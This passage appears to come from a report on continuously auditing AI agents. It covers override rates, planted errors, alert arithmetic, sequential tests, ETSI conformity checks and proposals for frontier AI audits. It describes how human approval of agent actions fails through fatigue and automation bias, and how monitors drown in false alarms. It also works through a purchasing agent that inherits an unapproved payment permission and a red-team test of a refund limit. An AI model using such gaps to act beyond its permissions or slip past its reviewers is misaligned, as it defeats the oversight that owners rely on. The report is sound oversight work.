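If buyers override none of 500 reviewed cases, something has almost certainly changed, and one possibility is that they have stopped reviewing. At a usual override rate of 4%, the chance of this result is 0.96^500, or about one in 730 million. It is about 4.6 standard errors below the usual rate, further from normal than the 35 overrides.

There are innocent explanations too. A new model may make fewer mistakes, or the month's cases may all have been routine reorders. The reject button may be broken, or rejections may not reach the log. Buyers may accept each recommendation and then correct the order in another system because that is quicker than filling in a form.

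The company can test whether buyers are still reviewing recommendations by adding a few with a clear mistake, such as a price ten times too high. If a buyer approves one, the company cancels it before an order goes out. If buyers used to catch eight out of ten and now catch none, they have probably stopped checking. If they still catch eight, a better model or easier cases are more likely explanations, and the company can use the fixed purchasing tasks to check whether the model has improved.

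Srivastava would give human oversight no credit as a safeguard unless someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. Srivastava also treats the claim that a person controls an action as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse it, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the method. Testing at a realistic workload makes sense because a buyer who catches every error in a quiet test of ten cases may miss most of them on a day with 200.

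### Evidence from hospital alerts

The largest body of evidence on overrides comes from clinical studies, where the roles are reversed because the software warns about a person's decision and the person overrides the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of warnings shown to clinicians prescribing drugs. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings.

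In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, from 63.4% to 100% for allergy warnings, and from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug interactions. A high override rate can therefore occur because clinicians are rightly ignoring useless warnings or because they are missing important ones.

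Poor warnings can be a major reason for repeated overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 warnings about 20 drugs and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the figure does not apply to all warnings.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can also turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians dismiss important warnings along with the rest. This habit raises the override rate in a hospital, but it would lower the rate for the purchasing agent, because accepting is the quickest way for a buyer to clear the screen.

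### Evidence on approving agents' actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Among recent agent studies, Anthropic's study of paid testers, described earlier, comes closest to an experiment on this bias. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, since only the text had changed.

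Overall, 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command, but the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is consistent with people paying less attention as requests accumulate, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default.

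Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, with a language model grading the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect different users and tasks.

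Interviews and accident reports suggest why people approve too many requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, participants described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time. Repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not explain what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Because the reports only cover problems, they can't show how often approval works.

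Approvals are also only one form of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and its API. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

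Fewer approvals therefore do not necessarily mean less oversight, and auditors need to count interruptions separately. It is less clear how well watching works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent's output review its approval requests less closely, but does not test this. An interruption rate also does not measure the problems that the person watching missed.

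### Breaking overrides down

When the override rate crosses a limit, the auditor can group the overrides by reason, task, reviewer and model version. Each group needs its own denominator. For example, twenty overrides of new suppliers mean little until the auditor knows how many new suppliers the buyers reviewed.

The reasons people give for overriding a check help to locate the fault. The purchasing form could offer "wrong price", "supplier not approved", "does not meet the need" and "other", with a box for comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, tested the value of such comments at a hospital group in Boston. They read samples of comments on 120 alert rules, investigated the complaints, and found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement. One alert warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Correcting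 it cut these alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

The wording of people's comments on alerts was much better for finding faulty rules than how often they commented. Comment frequency had an AUC of 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. Ranking rules by the share of comments with signs of annoyance, such as certain words and punctuation, gave an AUC of 0.723, and a trained classifier reached 0.738. The hospital group decided to read all comments every day, which was feasible because the comments averaged 25 characters.

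Some reasons people give for an override commit them to an action that an auditor can check later. In a study of blood pressure alerts, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians answered 283 of 1,243 alerts with "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". The patients' records should show whether they did. Similarly, if a buyer rejects an offer because a cheaper one exists, an auditor can check whether the buyer ordered the cheaper one.

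Breaking down override rates by task and reviewer can reveal differences that a stable overall rate hides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers that can be unsafe for people with certain genes. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The patient's history made an even larger difference. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and the published counts imply a rate of only about 4% for the rest. A specialty may have a high override rate because of its patients rather than careless doctors.

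Override rates are less reliable when they are based on few cases. If buyers usually override 4% of cases, a buyer who reviews 50 has a 13% chance of overriding none, so a zero for one person in one month means little. A cluster of overrides from one buyer can be more informative. Suppose ten buyers each review 50 cases, and one of them makes 20 of the 35 overrides. That buyer's rate is 40%, while the other nine have a combined rate of 3.3%. The buyer may be too strict, may handle the hardest cases, or may be the only one who reads the cases.

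A blind second review can help decide between these explanations. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* used one to study overrides of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. Reviewers judged a sample of 200 overrides from frequent overriders and 100 from other prescribers, without knowing each prescriber's override rate. The company could similarly ask a second buyer to judge a mix of accepted and rejected recommendations without seeing the first buyer's name or decision.

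An auditor comparing model versions should look at the same type of task under each, ideally with the same buyers. If the override rate for routine reorders jumps from 1% to 5% in the week of an update, but stays at 1% in another office still using the old version, the update is a likely cause. Running both versions on the same stored cases would provide stronger evidence, because both would be doing identical work.

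### Why override rates should not be used to rate staff

If managers treat overrides as a sign of slow or difficult staff, buyers have a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, perhaps correcting the order elsewhere. Rewarding overrides as a sign of diligence gives buyers a reason to reject harmless recommendations. Either way, the override rate begins to reflect what managers want, and the chart can no longer show whether the agent has changed. This argument is inferred from incentives rather than measured, but participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described pressure to keep work moving, which suggests that even a mild incentive could matter.

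The auditor still needs to compare reviewers, but can do so using codes instead of names. Managers can receive the results grouped by task and model version, and the auditor can ask for a name only when a second review has found a problem that depends on one person. The results of planted errors need the same protection. If most buyers miss these errors late in the afternoon, the company can give each buyer fewer cases or make the recommendations easier to check.

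## How does an automated alert become an audit finding?

An alert becomes a finding when someone has confirmed what happened, found no valid approval for it, and shown that the system failed to meet a stated criterion. Most alerts don't become findings. When the event being detected is rare, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones, so a company needs to limit false alarms before it can investigate the remaining alerts properly.

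### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls in a month, and ten of these calls are unauthorised. A detector catches 95% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about two working weeks to check them all.

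A reviewer who closed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of review quality. A better test is to add a few alerts with known answers, as with the planted errors for buyers, and count how many the reviewer recognises.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few unauthorised calls. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% removes an average of 900 false alerts a month, while raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% adds an average of half a true alert a month.

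A second check can do the same if it uses different evidence. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true alerts and clears 99% of the false ones. About nine true alerts and ten false ones remain, and a person can investigate those in a day or two. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate work, such as the quarterly supplier export, the second check will clear far fewer false alerts.

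The arithmetic applies to detectors that rely on estimates or judgments. Comparing hashes or permission lists rarely produces an alert by chance. False alarms from these comparisons come mostly from incomplete or late records, so the company can reduce them by keeping better records, without making the check less sensitive.

### What happens when a test runs every hour

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nothing has changed. If it runs every hour, it runs 8,760 times a year and gives about 438 false alarms, or one every 20 hours.

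The simplest remedy is to use a stricter significance level. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the company can divide 5% by the year's 8,760 tests, which gives a level of about 0.000006 for each test. But a test needs enough data to reach such a low p-value. With ten responses on each side, the shuffling test for model changes cannot produce a p-value below about 0.00001, so it would never raise an alarm at the stricter level, even if the provider had replaced the whole model.

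A similar problem arises when an auditor keeps adding data to one sample and retests the total each time. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. An auditor who kept testing forever would eventually get a false alarm.

#### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations over time, so it can detect a lasting change that no single measurement reveals. For a measurement x at time t, the running sum is

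S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The reference value k lies between the normal level and the level the company wants to detect. In normal times most measurements fall below k, so the sum stays near zero. After a lasting increase, the sum climbs until it reaches the alarm threshold.

Suppose buyers review 125 of the purchasing agent's recommendations a week and usually override five. The company sets k at 6 and the alarm threshold at 11. In six successive weeks, buyers override 5, 8, 7, 9, 8 and 10 recommendations. The running sum is 0, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12, so the chart raises an alert in the sixth week. A weekly chart with a limit at three standard deviations would not have raised an alert, because it would need 12 overrides in a single week.

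The table compares four rules for an hourly measurement that rises by one standard deviation and stays there. The cumulative sums are in standard deviations, and k is set half a standard deviation above normal.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Average time to detect the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the 5% level | 438 | 4 hours |
| Alarm at three standard deviations | 12 | 44 hours |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 4 | 26 | 8 hours |
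| Cumulative sum, alarm at 5 | 9 | 10 hours |

Moving from the 5% test to the stricter cumulative sum removes about 98% of the false alarms but delays detection by about six hours. This is a good tradeoff for detecting a slow decline in quality, but it would be a poor one for payments, where the company should compare permissions directly instead of waiting for a pattern.

These figures assume that noise is normally distributed and independent from hour to hour. Production data often isn't independent, because a busy morning affects several measurements in a row, and this makes false alarms more common. Before relying on a chart, the company should run it on old records from a period when nothing changed and count the false alarms.

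#### Tests that allow repeated looking

Some tests limit the false-alarm rate however often the auditor looks at the data. In one such test, the auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and updates it after each case. To check whether the override rate has doubled from 4% to 8%, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.08/0.04 = 2 for each override and by 0.92/0.96 ≈ 0.958 for each accepted recommendation. The auditor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

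If the rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the score after every case for years without the chance of a false alarm rising above 5%.

This guarantee also delays detection. If the true rate is 8% from the start, the score takes roughly 180 reviews to reach 20 and about 420 to reach 1,000, the threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%.

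The delay is much longer if the change comes late. After 500 ordinary reviews with 20 overrides, the score has fallen to about 0.0014. If the override rate then doubles, the score takes almost 600 more reviews to reach 20. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this extra delay because its sum cannot fall below zero, but it lacks the lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. The score therefore suits questions with a definite start, such as whether a new release is worse than the old one, while the chart is better for changes that could come at any time.

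### One alert from the purchasing agent

On 15 September, the daily comparison of permissions detects the payment permission described earlier, which the agent inherited when the Purchasing group received the role "Invoice clerk".

A program first preserves the evidence. It copies the group's membership, the role's permissions, the access system's change log, the agent's tool list and the current baseline to a store that the administrators cannot edit. It also suspends the automatic deletion of the agent's traces. Both steps must come before any repair, because removing the role would also remove the best proof that the agent had it.

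The company can restrict the agent before finishing its investigation. Payments are hard to undo, so it blocks the payment tool at once but lets the agent keep recommending purchases. Srivastava's R-BED proposal requires a restriction on a serious risk to use a control outside the model that closes the path to harm, so adding a line to the agent's instructions would not be enough. Letting the agent handle only 5% of orders would reduce the number of possible payments but would not prevent any particular one.

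Next, the auditor looks for an approval. The approval system contains a request from 14 September, signed by the head of purchasing, to give "purchasing staff" the new role. The request predates the change, so a program that matched only the group and the role would have closed the alert. The auditor reads the text and concludes that "staff" does not include a software account. The head of purchasing confirms this, but the auditor relies mainly on the written request because people may remember their intentions differently after a problem.

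The auditor then confirms the alert with a second source. The access records show that the agent should be able to pay, but an unrecorded rule on the payment server might still prevent it. Before the block, the program had run a permission check on the payment server to see whether the agent's account could pay a €10 test invoice, and the check had passed. The server's log shows no payments by the agent since the change.

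To judge severity, the auditor considers what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Srivastava classifies a risk by its possible consequences before considering any controls, so that a good control cannot make a dangerous permission look minor. Here the agent could have paid a false invoice, perhaps many times, because the role has no daily limit. It did not actually do so, which reduces the damage, but the gap is just as serious.

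The auditor records this finding:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The baseline of 1 September allows the agent no payments |
| Condition | The agent's account could pay up to €2,000 per invoice from 10:05 on 14 September to 08:40 on 15 September |
| Evidence | Saved access records, the payment server's answer and its payment log |
| Cause | The agent shared a group with staff and inherited their new role |
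| Effect | No payments, but no limit on their number |
| Correction | Move the agent to its own group and search other staff groups for software accounts |

Finally, the company corrects the cause and retests. Once the agent has its own group, the program repeats the search for inherited permissions, and the payment server must refuse a test payment from the agent. The agent should still be able to read prices, and staff should still be able to pay invoices. Srivastava recommends that people who make a serious repair not verify it themselves.

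A single refused payment is reasonable evidence here because the server applies a fixed rule. A filter or a model needs more tests. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent, a control stops all 25 forced attempts to exceed a refund limit. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% maximum set beforehand, so the claim remains unresolved. After a new control stops all 60 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 6.0% and the claim passes.

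#### Other ways the alert could have ended

If the head of purchasing had approved the payment permission for the agent by name, the alert would not have led to a finding about the permission, though the late baseline update might still have broken a record-keeping rule. If the payment server had never honoured the role, the auditor would have recorded a false alarm and the reason for it. Without the access log, the auditor might have had to leave the case undecided.

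The company should keep the records of closed alerts too. A second person can then re-examine a sample, and the engineers can see which rule causes most of the false alarms.

#### Which steps need a person

| Step | What a program can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copy the records and suspend deletion | Whether evidence exists outside the listed systems |
| Check for an approval | Search for a matching, earlier record | Whether the approval covers this case |
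| Confirm with a second source | Query the other system and compare | Whether the two sources are really independent |
| Judge severity | Calculate amounts, durations and numbers of people | How serious the possible harm is |
| Restrict the system | Apply a restriction agreed beforehand | Whether stopping the work would do more harm |
| Record a finding | Fill in dates, versions and evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
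| Correct and retest | Run the tests | Whether the correction removes the cause |

The first step needs the least judgement, and a program can complete it within seconds. Rating severity needs the most judgement, because the same permission can be trivial in one department and dangerous in another. A company can still save time by agreeing some answers in advance, for example that any unapproved payment permission leads to an immediate block.

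### ETSI's method for automated conformity checks

An auditor can follow these steps only if the criterion is exact enough to test. In January 2026, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a procedure for making criteria testable in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008). The procedure starts with a general requirement and ends with a conformity status, which shows whether the system meets its requirements. The document includes an invented example about an assistant that summarises support tickets and drafts replies.

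| Step | What the specification asks for | Personal-data example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | One document that combines the relevant laws, standards and policies | Prevent readable personal data in outputs and logs |
| Risk | The possible harms, each linked to a requirement that someone can measure | The model copies a customer's name, email address or phone number into a summary or log |
| Metric | A quantity with a unit | The share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data |
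| Measurement | A documented, automated method and its sources of uncertainty | A model that recognises names and a search for typical patterns |
| Threshold | A limit that suits the system's use and risk | At most 0.5% |
| Conformity status | A status that the assessor issues, adjusts or revokes according to the results | 0.3% measured, so "conformant" |

If sources conflict, law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and internal policy. The system's owner then writes the metrics, measurements and thresholds in a machine-readable document that directly configures the checks. Stakeholders approve this document before the first assessment and again after significant changes to the system, its data or its requirements.

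Each requirement has its own schedule. In the example, the company scans for personal data every week and at each deployment, and keeps the evidence for 180 days. Events such as a fall in performance or a security anomaly can also start an assessment. A deployer can include a supplier's results by having a program query the supplier's conformity status, which would help with a hosted model if the provider offered such a service.

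#### Testing the 0.3% result

The company's threshold is 0.5%, and the reported value for July 2025 is 0.3%, so the assistant passes. But 0.3% is the share of entries in which the scanner detected personal data. If the scanner detects only half of the entries that contain personal data and raises no false alarms, the true share is 0.6%, and the assistant should fail.

More generally, let s be the share of leaks that the scanner finds and f the share of clean entries that it wrongly flags. The measured share m and the true share p are related by

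m = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (m − f) / (s − f)

If the scanner raises no false alarms, the assistant meets its 0.5% limit only if the scanner finds at least 60% of the leaks, since 0.3% / 0.6 = 0.5%. False alarms inflate the reported figure, so the assistant can meet the limit even if the scanner misses more leaks. If the scanner finds half of the leaks but also flags 0.1% of clean entries, the true share is about 0.4%. The example gives neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate, so the reported 0.3% is not enough to determine whether the assistant meets its limit.

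ETSI requires companies to identify the known sources of uncertainty in each measurement, including any from AI in the measuring tool. It recommends quantifying the variation or documenting it in another way. The personal-data example does neither, although its scanner uses an AI model to find names. The company could plant 200 made-up names and phone numbers in test tickets, have the assistant repeat them, and count how many the scanner finds. If it finds 180, s is about 90%, and if the scanner raises no false alarms, the true share is about 0.33%.

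The number of entries matters too. Three leaks in 1,000 entries give a measured share of 0.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. Thirty leaks in 10,000 entries give the same share with an interval from about 0.2% to 0.43%, which is below the limit. A company should therefore compare the upper end of the interval with the limit, not only the measured share.

A monthly average can also hide a bad week. If the share was 0.1% in three weeks and 0.9% in the fourth, the monthly figure is still 0.3%. Even when the monthly figure passes, any individual leak may need a response, and in a month with 100,000 entries, 0.3% means 300 detected leaks.

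#### When a check fails

ETSI's second example concerns a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. The company compares current data with the training data every day, using the population stability index (PSI). The PSI divides the data into groups and compares each group's current share pᵢ with its earlier share qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If cheap products made up half of the orders in the training data and make up three quarters now, the PSI is 0.25 × ln(1.5) + 0.25 × ln(2), or about 0.27. ETSI's example has the same PSI and a limit of 0.20. In that example, the PSI has been above the limit for three days in a row, so the assessment report changes the status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and includes a plan to retrain the model on recent data within eight days.

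Waiting for three bad days reduces false alarms but delays the response by at least two days. Retraining automatically is riskier, because a broken data feed can produce the same PSI as a change in customers' habits, and retraining on faulty data would build the fault into the model. Someone should establish the cause before the company retrains.

ETSI uses the word "finding" for a deviation that the software has detected, before anyone has looked for an approval or a measurement error. Under the definition used for the purchasing agent, this is still an alert. The difference matters if a failed check can revoke a status automatically, as ETSI envisages for a "living certificate". If a system has 40 metrics and each fails by chance in 1% of weeks, at least one will fail in about a third of weeks. ETSI requires a schedule for every check but no correction for repeated or multiple testing,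 so the company has to add that correction itself.

### The medical proof of concept

The practical evidence for ETSI's method is thin. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, applied it to one system, which answers questions about medical images and was trained on a public set of radiology images. The criteria came from a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by IG-NB, an association of German bodies that certify such devices.

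The study illustrates how an assessor can turn an industry guideline into measurements of a working model. Knoblauch and Shrestha applied only part of the questionnaire, so the study does not show that the method can cover a full set of requirements. Their abstract reports no rates for detected faults or false alarms. The system answers questions about images, so we can learn little from it about agents, whose tools and permissions can change.

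Knoblauch works at the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, which played a key role in writing the ETSI specification, according to the institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. An independent team has more reason to look for cases where the method fails.

Knoblauch and Großmann (2023), in *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning*, describe a cloud security pilot of an earlier version of the method, which covered two services for exchanging sensitive data between banks and regulators. Software collected evidence from both services, and the certifying body issued a certificate after a successful evaluation. The pilot confirmed that the process was technically possible, but people still had to translate the requirements into checks and assess the results. Knoblauch and Großmann also acknowledge that automation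 had reduced some aspects of the quality assessment, and that the audited company could alter evidence held on its own premises.

*Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026), a later paper by the method's developers, presents a more ambitious process that produces a "continuously valid declaration of conformity". Such a declaration can be only as current as the evidence behind it. If the scanner's miss rate comes from a test in January and the company replaces the scanner in March, that test no longer supports the weekly percentages produced after the change.

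### Evidence that expires

Srivastava's R-BED proposal gives each piece of evidence a validity period and a list of dependencies. A record states which versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and controls were in use during the test. It also has a review date and, if necessary, an expiry date. A system's approval cannot last longer than the evidence it depends on.

Each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change is a patch, minor or major. Srivastava suggests these default effects:

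| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing approval until a deadline, but it cannot justify giving the system wider powers. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported is unresolved again, and someone has to reconsider the approval.

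The evidence that the purchasing agent declines a test payment depends critically on the model and the instructions. The evidence that the mail filter blocks outside addresses depends critically on the filter, and perhaps peripherally on the model. A major model change therefore invalidates the payment evidence and requires a review of the filter evidence, but doesn't affect the evidence about who may read the supplier register. The company can then repeat a few tests and keep the rest of the audit.

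The method's main weakness is that people have to write the list of dependencies and may leave something out. As a partial safeguard, a record that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch. This safeguard doesn't cover a record that lists four of its five dependencies, although Srivastava classes the omission as a defect. The method also does not add up small changes. Twenty patches could effectively replace the agent's instructions without affecting any evidence that lists those instructions only as relevant, so the company needs its own limit on accumulated changes.

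If a statistical test suggests that the provider has changed the model without disclosing it, the company doesn't know whether the change is minor or major. It is safest to assume the change is major until the provider explains it or the agent passes its approval tests again.

Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. The refund agent in its worked example is invented, as are all of the agent's test results. Srivastava says so, describes the table's values as illustrative defaults, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. Companies can still adopt the idea of recording each piece of evidence with its date and what it depends on, but they have no data yet on how much work the records would take.

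### When an alert should start a re-audit

An event-triggered re-audit is much more expensive than investigating one alert, so a company should not start one at every alarm. If it did, even the stricter cumulative-sum chart above would cause about nine unnecessary audits a year for one quantity measured hourly. The company should investigate the alert first, and call the auditors back if the result casts doubt on other conclusions of the last audit.

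| Signal | First response | Condition for a re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Save the test responses, look for a notice or approval, and repeat the approval tests | The agent fails an approval test, or nobody can explain a confirmed change |
| New tool or permission | Save the access records, and block anything that can send money or data outside | The agent used it without approval, or the company wants to keep it and it allows a new kind of action |
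| Unusual tool use | Save the trace and the request, and look for a task record that the agent did not write | No legitimate task explains the use, or the new work will become permanent |
| Missing trace | Wait for late records, then match the calls by identifier | The calls took an unrecorded route, or too many remain unexplained to support the last audit's conclusions |
| Failed safety check | Separate blocked actions from crashes and from checks that never ran | A forbidden action got through, or nobody can reconstruct what happened while the check was down |
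| Repeated override | Group the overrides by task, reviewer and model version | A blind second review confirms that the agent has become worse, or planted errors show that reviewers have stopped checking |

The company should write these conditions down before the first alert, with numbers where possible. For example, it might set the limit for missing traces at 0.5% of a week's calls still unexplained after three days. Otherwise the people who run the agent will choose the limit when they already know which choice would spare them an audit.

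Two weak signals together can justify a re-audit. For example, if traces start to disappear in the same hour that a new access key first appears, a new unrecorded route is a more likely explanation than two separate accidents.

Approved changes can also require a re-audit. If the company decides that the purchasing agent should pay small invoices after all, no check will raise an alert once the new permission is in the baseline. But the last audit examined an agent that could only recommend purchases. The auditors would have to examine how the agent verifies an invoice, who can stop a payment, and whether the mail and payment tools are safe together. They could skip the price comparisons if the model and the instructions for comparing offers have not changed.

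## Who checks between audits, and what do the rules require?

Between audits, the deployer has to do most of the checks on its own agents, because it controls their instructions, tools and permissions. Only the provider knows for certain which model answered. Some laws require companies to keep monitoring their systems and others require an audit by a certain date, but none of the rules described here requires a continuous audit.

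### What each party can see and change

| Party | Can see | Can change | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, serving settings, filters and release records, but rarely the deployer's permissions | The model and the software that serves it | Wants to keep customers and protect trade secrets |
| Deployer | Instructions, tools, permissions, traces and overrides, but not a hosted model's weights | Everything except the hosted model | Wants the agent to keep working |
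| Internal audit | Whatever the company holds, if the board grants access | Nothing in the audited system | Reports to the board, but the company pays its staff |
| Outside auditor | What the contract or the law allows | Nothing in the audited system | Needs a good reputation, but may want the client's next contract |

The auditors should not change the system, because they would later have to review their own repairs. In the purchasing example, the team that runs the agent can block a payment tool within minutes, but it may hesitate in a busy week. Internal auditors have less reason to hesitate, but they may hear about the problem only if the team tells them. The company should therefore send serious alerts to the team and the auditors at the same time.

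### When the deployer answers for the provider's model

Suppose a company uses a hosted model to rank job applicants, and the provider changes the model's safety filter. A rejected applicant will complain to the company, not the provider. The company can prove that its own instructions and permissions stayed the same, but it may not know that the filter changed, because the public contracts that Facchini read don't require providers to give notice.

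A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask for terms like these:

| Term | What the provider agrees to do | What the deployer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce changes to weights, serving settings and filters 30 days ahead, and emergency changes within a day | Repeat the approval tests before most changes |
| Version records | Return an identifier with each response, and keep a dated list of what each identifier covers | Match every trace to the approved baseline |
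| Access to evidence | Supply itemised usage data and, after an alert, the deployment records | Find the cause of a difference |
| Auditor's access | Give the same evidence to an auditor whom the deployer appoints | Obtain an independent conclusion |
| Overlap | Keep the old version available until the notice period ends | Avoid using an untested version |

If auditors come once a year and need three months for their work, the provider should keep these records for at least 15 months.

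Small customers usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, but one auditor could examine the provider's release records and publish a conclusion for all customers. Information security already has something similar. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that AI developers hold security certifications and typically disclose them online. These increase confidence in particular technical claims, but a customer cannot tell from a security certificate whether the model running yesterday was the approved one.

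### Matching audits to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The auditors would have deep access to confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company as well as its products, because a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally.

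The proposal matches the frequency of each check to the speed at which its subject changes:

| Speed of change | Examples | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, incident response | A deep audit once or twice a year |
| In separate events | Training runs, releases, incidents | A review after each event |
| Fast | Model behaviour, configuration, users' habits | Continuous automated monitoring with alerts |

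For the purchasing agent, auditors could review once a year who may approve new permissions, repeat the approval tests after each model change, and let a program compare the permissions every hour. Besides how quickly something changes, Brundage and colleagues mention the effect on risk and the level of confidence the audit must provide. Payment permissions may change only once in three years, but they still need frequent checks because the company may be unable to recover a payment.

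The proposal also includes live certification. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way the company offers the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until a reviewer had examined the change. Deciding what counts as material is difficult because AI auditors have no agreed equivalent of the established thresholds that financial auditors use. A certificate could spend much of the year under review if the threshold were strict, or remain valid after the system had become very different if it were loose.

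Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches current best practice, for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, so auditors cannot currently rule out serious deception by a developer.

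Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain from greater demand for audits.

### Internal audit at AI companies

Gomez and colleagues published their proposal on internal audit, a function inside the company that reports directly to the board, in December 2025. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and of governance. Conclusions about models go out of date fastest and those about governance slowest, but a governance audit can miss technical failures. For example, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

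Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, major AI models appear about every 110 days, so about three releases could fall between two annual audits. The proposal therefore combines several frequencies:

- annual audits for governance and stable controls
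- quarterly or half-yearly audits of selected areas, for example after a serious incident
- rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected problem arises
- continuous auditing, mainly for access controls, logs and other system-level controls.

Even a rapid review would take about 40% to 50% of the time between two releases. Continuous auditing is faster, but Gomez and colleagues consider it the least mature and most technically demanding of these options.

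A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in specialists. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely internal one by 2024.

Auditors' conclusions also depend on what the company lets them see. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and procedures and system documents show how it designed its controls. Only interviews, incident records and technical data can show whether the controls work. If the company withholds these, the auditors should give limited assurance and explain what they could not establish.

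The proposal compares options but does not test them at a company. Outsiders also have reason to doubt an internal audit, because the company employs or hires the people who audit it. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit insufficient on its own for this reason, though it can still warn the board early and collect evidence for outside auditors.

### Confidentiality, cost and self-review

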